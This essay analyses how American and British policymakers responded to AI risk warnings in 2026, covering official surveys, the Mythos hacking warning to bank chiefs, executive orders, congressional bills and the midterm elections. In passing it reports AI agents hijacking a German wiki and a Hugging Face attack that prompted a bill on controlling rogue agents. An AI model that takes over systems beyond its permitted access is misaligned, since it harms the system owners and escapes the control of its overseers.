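Surveys of policymakers are scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, found only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a poll of 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars. More surveys have appeared since, but most cover regulation or personal use and provide little evidence of what officials think AI can do.

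*What Washington Says About AGI* (16 January 2026) used Claude to find and score public statements by members of Congress. It counted roughly 20 members who took the prospect of artificial general intelligence seriously, and this awareness didn't divide along party lines. Claude found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Most of those who did speak about AI focused on competition with China.

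The count may not reflect what members of Congress know about AI, because some who say nothing may know a lot and some who talk about superintelligence may just be repeating a briefing. It also predates Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, so it is useful as a baseline but not as a guide to Congress in December.

*AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, April 2026) reported a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches. Officials may therefore be asking chatbots about AI itself. Unless a model searches the web, it has no information about events after its training, so it could easily give an official an outdated account of what AI can do.

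Policymakers who use AI can still be unsure what to do about it. On 2 March 2026, a poll of Ohio's 132 legislators received 40 replies, a response rate of about 30%. Most respondents used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient, but they were unsure how to regulate it and who should do so, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Congressional aides seemed a little more certain, with 57% favoring a combination of federal and state rules in a survey described in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026).

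The survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) comes closest to measuring belief in the warnings. It drew 111 national security professionals, including current and former officials, military officers and academics, and opened on 30 April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Some of them may think the risk is just about acceptable, so the share who consider it too high may be smaller, and may not be a majority.

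The Institute for Security and Technology reports that 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not typical officials. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the survey. The result still shows that some well-informed people in the security field don't automatically put leadership ahead of avoiding catastrophe.

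A better survey would ask legislators and their staff the same questions as the LEAP forecasting panel, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete by a given date. Researchers could then compare their answers with those of the public and the experts, and later with the actual outcomes.

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case in 2026 of officials believing a warning came in April. Anthropic had discussed Mythos's hacking abilities with US officials before it announced the model. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the heads of several of the largest American banks to make sure they were taking precautions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs* lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and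 Goldman Sachs among those called in. Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay (2026) noted in *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü* that Canada's central bank and large banks held a similar meeting.

*Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and said the bankers were in Washington that day anyway. That makes the meeting a little less dramatic than it sounds. But it took place within days of the announcement, when the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was fighting the company in court.

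Officials therefore didn't need to be on good terms with the company to take its warning seriously. This is likely because other people can check a claim about software flaws, and because the warning concerned something the Treasury was already responsible for. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, connects Bessent's concern to banks' fears that an outage would leave them unable to send money. A threat to the payment system is harder for a finance minister to ignore than a benchmark score. This is the sort of persuasion that Meyer and colleagues had in mind.

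#### Belief without access

The Federal Reserve then had trouble protecting itself. It still didn't have access to Mythos on 15 July, more than three months after it warned the banks, according to a CNBC report republished as *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). About 50 organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, had access in April, and Anthropic added more than 150 in June. Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate, "We are not the deciders as to who has access."

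The Fed believed the warning and passed it on, but other people controlled the model, and the Fed spent the summer asking for access so that it could find weaknesses in its own systems. It may have benefited indirectly, since companies with access could fix flaws in software that the Fed also uses.

Other institutions used those months to start patching, according to the same report, but it is hard to tell how much the April meeting contributed. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, couldn't attend, yet his bank had access to Mythos and strong reason to use it. Legal worries may also have discouraged banks from sharing the vulnerabilities they found. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by sending their vulnerabilities to the hub, Gold Eagle.

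#### From 90 days to 30

Mythos also changed national policy, though less than some officials wanted. President Donald Trump had favoured minimal regulation of AI. By spring 2026, the White House had drafted an order allowing the government to review the most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign a version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

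On 2 June, Trump signed a narrower order with a 30-day window. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using this framework to create mandatory licensing. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said Sacks secured the shorter window and the voluntary approach while others pushed for mandatory testing. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had opposed the draft and OpenAI had supported it.

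Mythos probably caused the change of course. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that more powerful models, Mythos in particular, had alarmed federal officials. The order also deals almost entirely with cybersecurity, which matches the warning. A general shift in views about AI would likely have produced a broader order.

Kingdon's account helps explain the form the order took, because Mythos gave the administration a reason to return to ideas that were already available. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had cancelled on his first day back in office. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let a federal agency test their major new models before and after release.

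The order didn't define the models it covered, and the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money in the 2027 budget for the order's new clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service warned that dangerous models could escape review if developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the window was too short.

The administration also treated the new capability as an opportunity. Anyone who believes a model is very good at hacking has a reason to want it. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

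Although the administration had just ruled out compulsory licensing, it was willing to intervene much more forcefully in a single case. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the controls before the end of the month.

### Congress after the Hugging Face attack

By September 2026, Congress was paying attention to the warnings. Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. Senator Bernie Sanders held a briefing with experts for his colleagues. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) describes how members of both parties raised worries about AI when Bessent testified to a House committee on 15 September.

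It is harder to show that this attention changed anything. Hawley sent his letter on 9 September and asked for documents by 1 October. OpenAI had already investigated the attack and published a detailed report, as the company pointed out in Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, so those steps can't have been a response to his inquiry. OpenAI's new disclosure rules appeared a week after the letter, but they also followed press reports about its agents hijacking a German wiki, so the letter may have made little difference.

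The dates also suggest that the main bills in Congress were not simply a response to the summer's incidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, soon after the attack became public. It would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and accept outside audits. But it grew out of a 269-page draft they had released on 4 June, more than a month before the attack. Similarly, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing* (2026) dates the announcement of Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence to 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned.

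The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency develop ways to discover and control AI agents. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, so its link to the incidents is clearer than that of the earlier proposals. For those, the incidents probably brought attention and supporters to work already under way.

None of these bills had become law by early December. In July, the House Science Committee approved 11 bills that made up most of Obernolte and Trahan's package, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original draft would have had to go through up to eight committees, each with its own priorities. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for the most capable models, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee,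 where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

In 2024, a Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safe, but Congress did little to follow up. The proposal was public and members of both parties had helped write it, so ignorance can't fully explain the inaction.

#### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That spring, 65% of Americans had told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the exit poll goes further because it links the issue to how people voted.

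However, the exit poll combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about electricity bills or land. The Senate seems to have read the result that way. On 9 November, it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers. No bill on the safety of frontier models had got that far.

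*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would require more incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Researchers had been warning about recursive self-improvement for months. The new text is some evidence that their warnings had reached a legislator who understood them, though it doesn't show which ones.

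House members from both parties also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts to work out what happened and advise Congress. This could help lawmakers understand incidents better than the Australian officials who rated the breach of their Medicare portal "low" impact, but it won't do much to give them the authority to act. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, and the Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a Trump veto.

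### American states and the UK

States can act without waiting for Congress. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that in mid-September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. California had already passed the law, so the September warnings can explain only why Newsom sped it up. The article also lists him among the possible 2028 presidential candidates rushing to show that they took AI seriously. A politician can both believe a warning and see an advantage in responding to it, and outsiders usually can't tell which mattered more.

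Illinois also has a frontier safety law, but its future, like that of California's and New York's, depends partly on the federal government. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bring all three under federal law, while Trahan's new version would override only weaker state rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous, arguing that one national approach was necessary to compete with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The states had responded to the warnings, and the dispute was over whether they had the authority to do so.

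The UK is the opposite case. Its AI Security Institute was among the first government bodies to test Mythos, so its ministers had unusually good information. Yet the UK has no frontier AI bill. The nearest thing in 2026 was an amendment co-sponsored by 11 members of parliament from three parties. It would have required a minister to report on the causes of AI emergencies and to consider superintelligence as one of them. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes this as the first time the UK Parliament had considered binding powers designed around catastrophic AI risk. But tabling an amendment requires only a few members and doesn't commit the government to anything.

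Some of the sponsors had signed up to a campaign by the group ControlAI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI recalls that the first few supporters were the hardest to win because they took the greatest risk with their reputations. After 40 or 50 had joined, existing supporters began to introduce colleagues, and others signed up more easily. This account is plausible, though it is the campaign's description of its own success. It suggests that the number of politicians who publicly endorse a warning can jump without new evidence, and that some had privately believed the warning but kept quiet before then.

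### Ignorance or disagreement?

In 2026, some leaders had plainly heard the warnings and thought other things mattered more, though people who consider a warning important often assume that anyone who doesn't act on it can't have understood it. When Trump called off the May signing, he said he was worried about America's lead over China. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open model, Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," and complained that America was tying itself in knots.

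Two officials can agree about a danger and still reach opposite decisions. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if:

reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of the precaution

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two officials think an AI-enabled attack on the payment system would cost $200 billion, and that 60 more days of testing would lower its probability by one percentage point. The extra testing is then worth $2 billion. An official who thinks the delay would cost $1 billion should support it, while a colleague who thinks it would cost $5 billion because Chinese companies would win the customers should oppose it. A better briefing on what the model can do wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because they disagree about the cost of the delay.

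The competition argument is strongest when a rival will soon release a similar model with no restrictions, because a delay at home then does little to prevent an attack. The best reply is that defenders can use the delay to fix their software, which is why selected companies got early access to Mythos. How much they can fix in 30 or 90 days is a factual question, and so is the size of America's lead. A 60-day delay matters far more if that lead is three months than if it is two years.

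Others worry about the harm false alarms can do. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argues that states shouldn't be able to use the smallest possibility of existential disaster to justify extreme precautions. In his view, developers learn to reduce AI's flaws by deploying models and making small, varied mistakes. This is reasonable for errors that stay small and people can correct, but much less convincing for errors that could be very large or permanent. His opponents mostly disagree with him about how likely those are.

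Decision-makers can also hear a warning and not believe it. On 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged slower development. Three months earlier, Trump had signed an order acknowledging that advanced AI raised new national security concerns. He seems to have accepted the warning about hacking and rejected the one about takeover. That position is coherent, whether or not it is correct, because the hacking warning came with flaws that engineers could inspect, while the takeover warning is a forecast.

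A leader's stated reason may not be the real one. It is easier to cite competition with China in public than objections from donors, and the reported phone calls before the May cancellation could have supplied the argument, the pressure or both. An apparent judgement may also rest on ignorance. An official who says growth matters more than a remote risk may be thinking of the chatbots of two years ago, and might weigh the two differently if she had seen a current model break into a network.

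One way to tell whether an official disagrees with a warning or hasn't understood it is to ask her to describe it accurately in her own words and say what evidence would change her mind. If she can do both, she probably disagrees; otherwise, she may not have understood it. Governments could also commit themselves before the evidence arrives. Under the June order, agencies had until 1 August to set up a process for deciding when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". But the tests are classified, so outsiders can't check them, and the developer of a model that qualifies can still decline the review.
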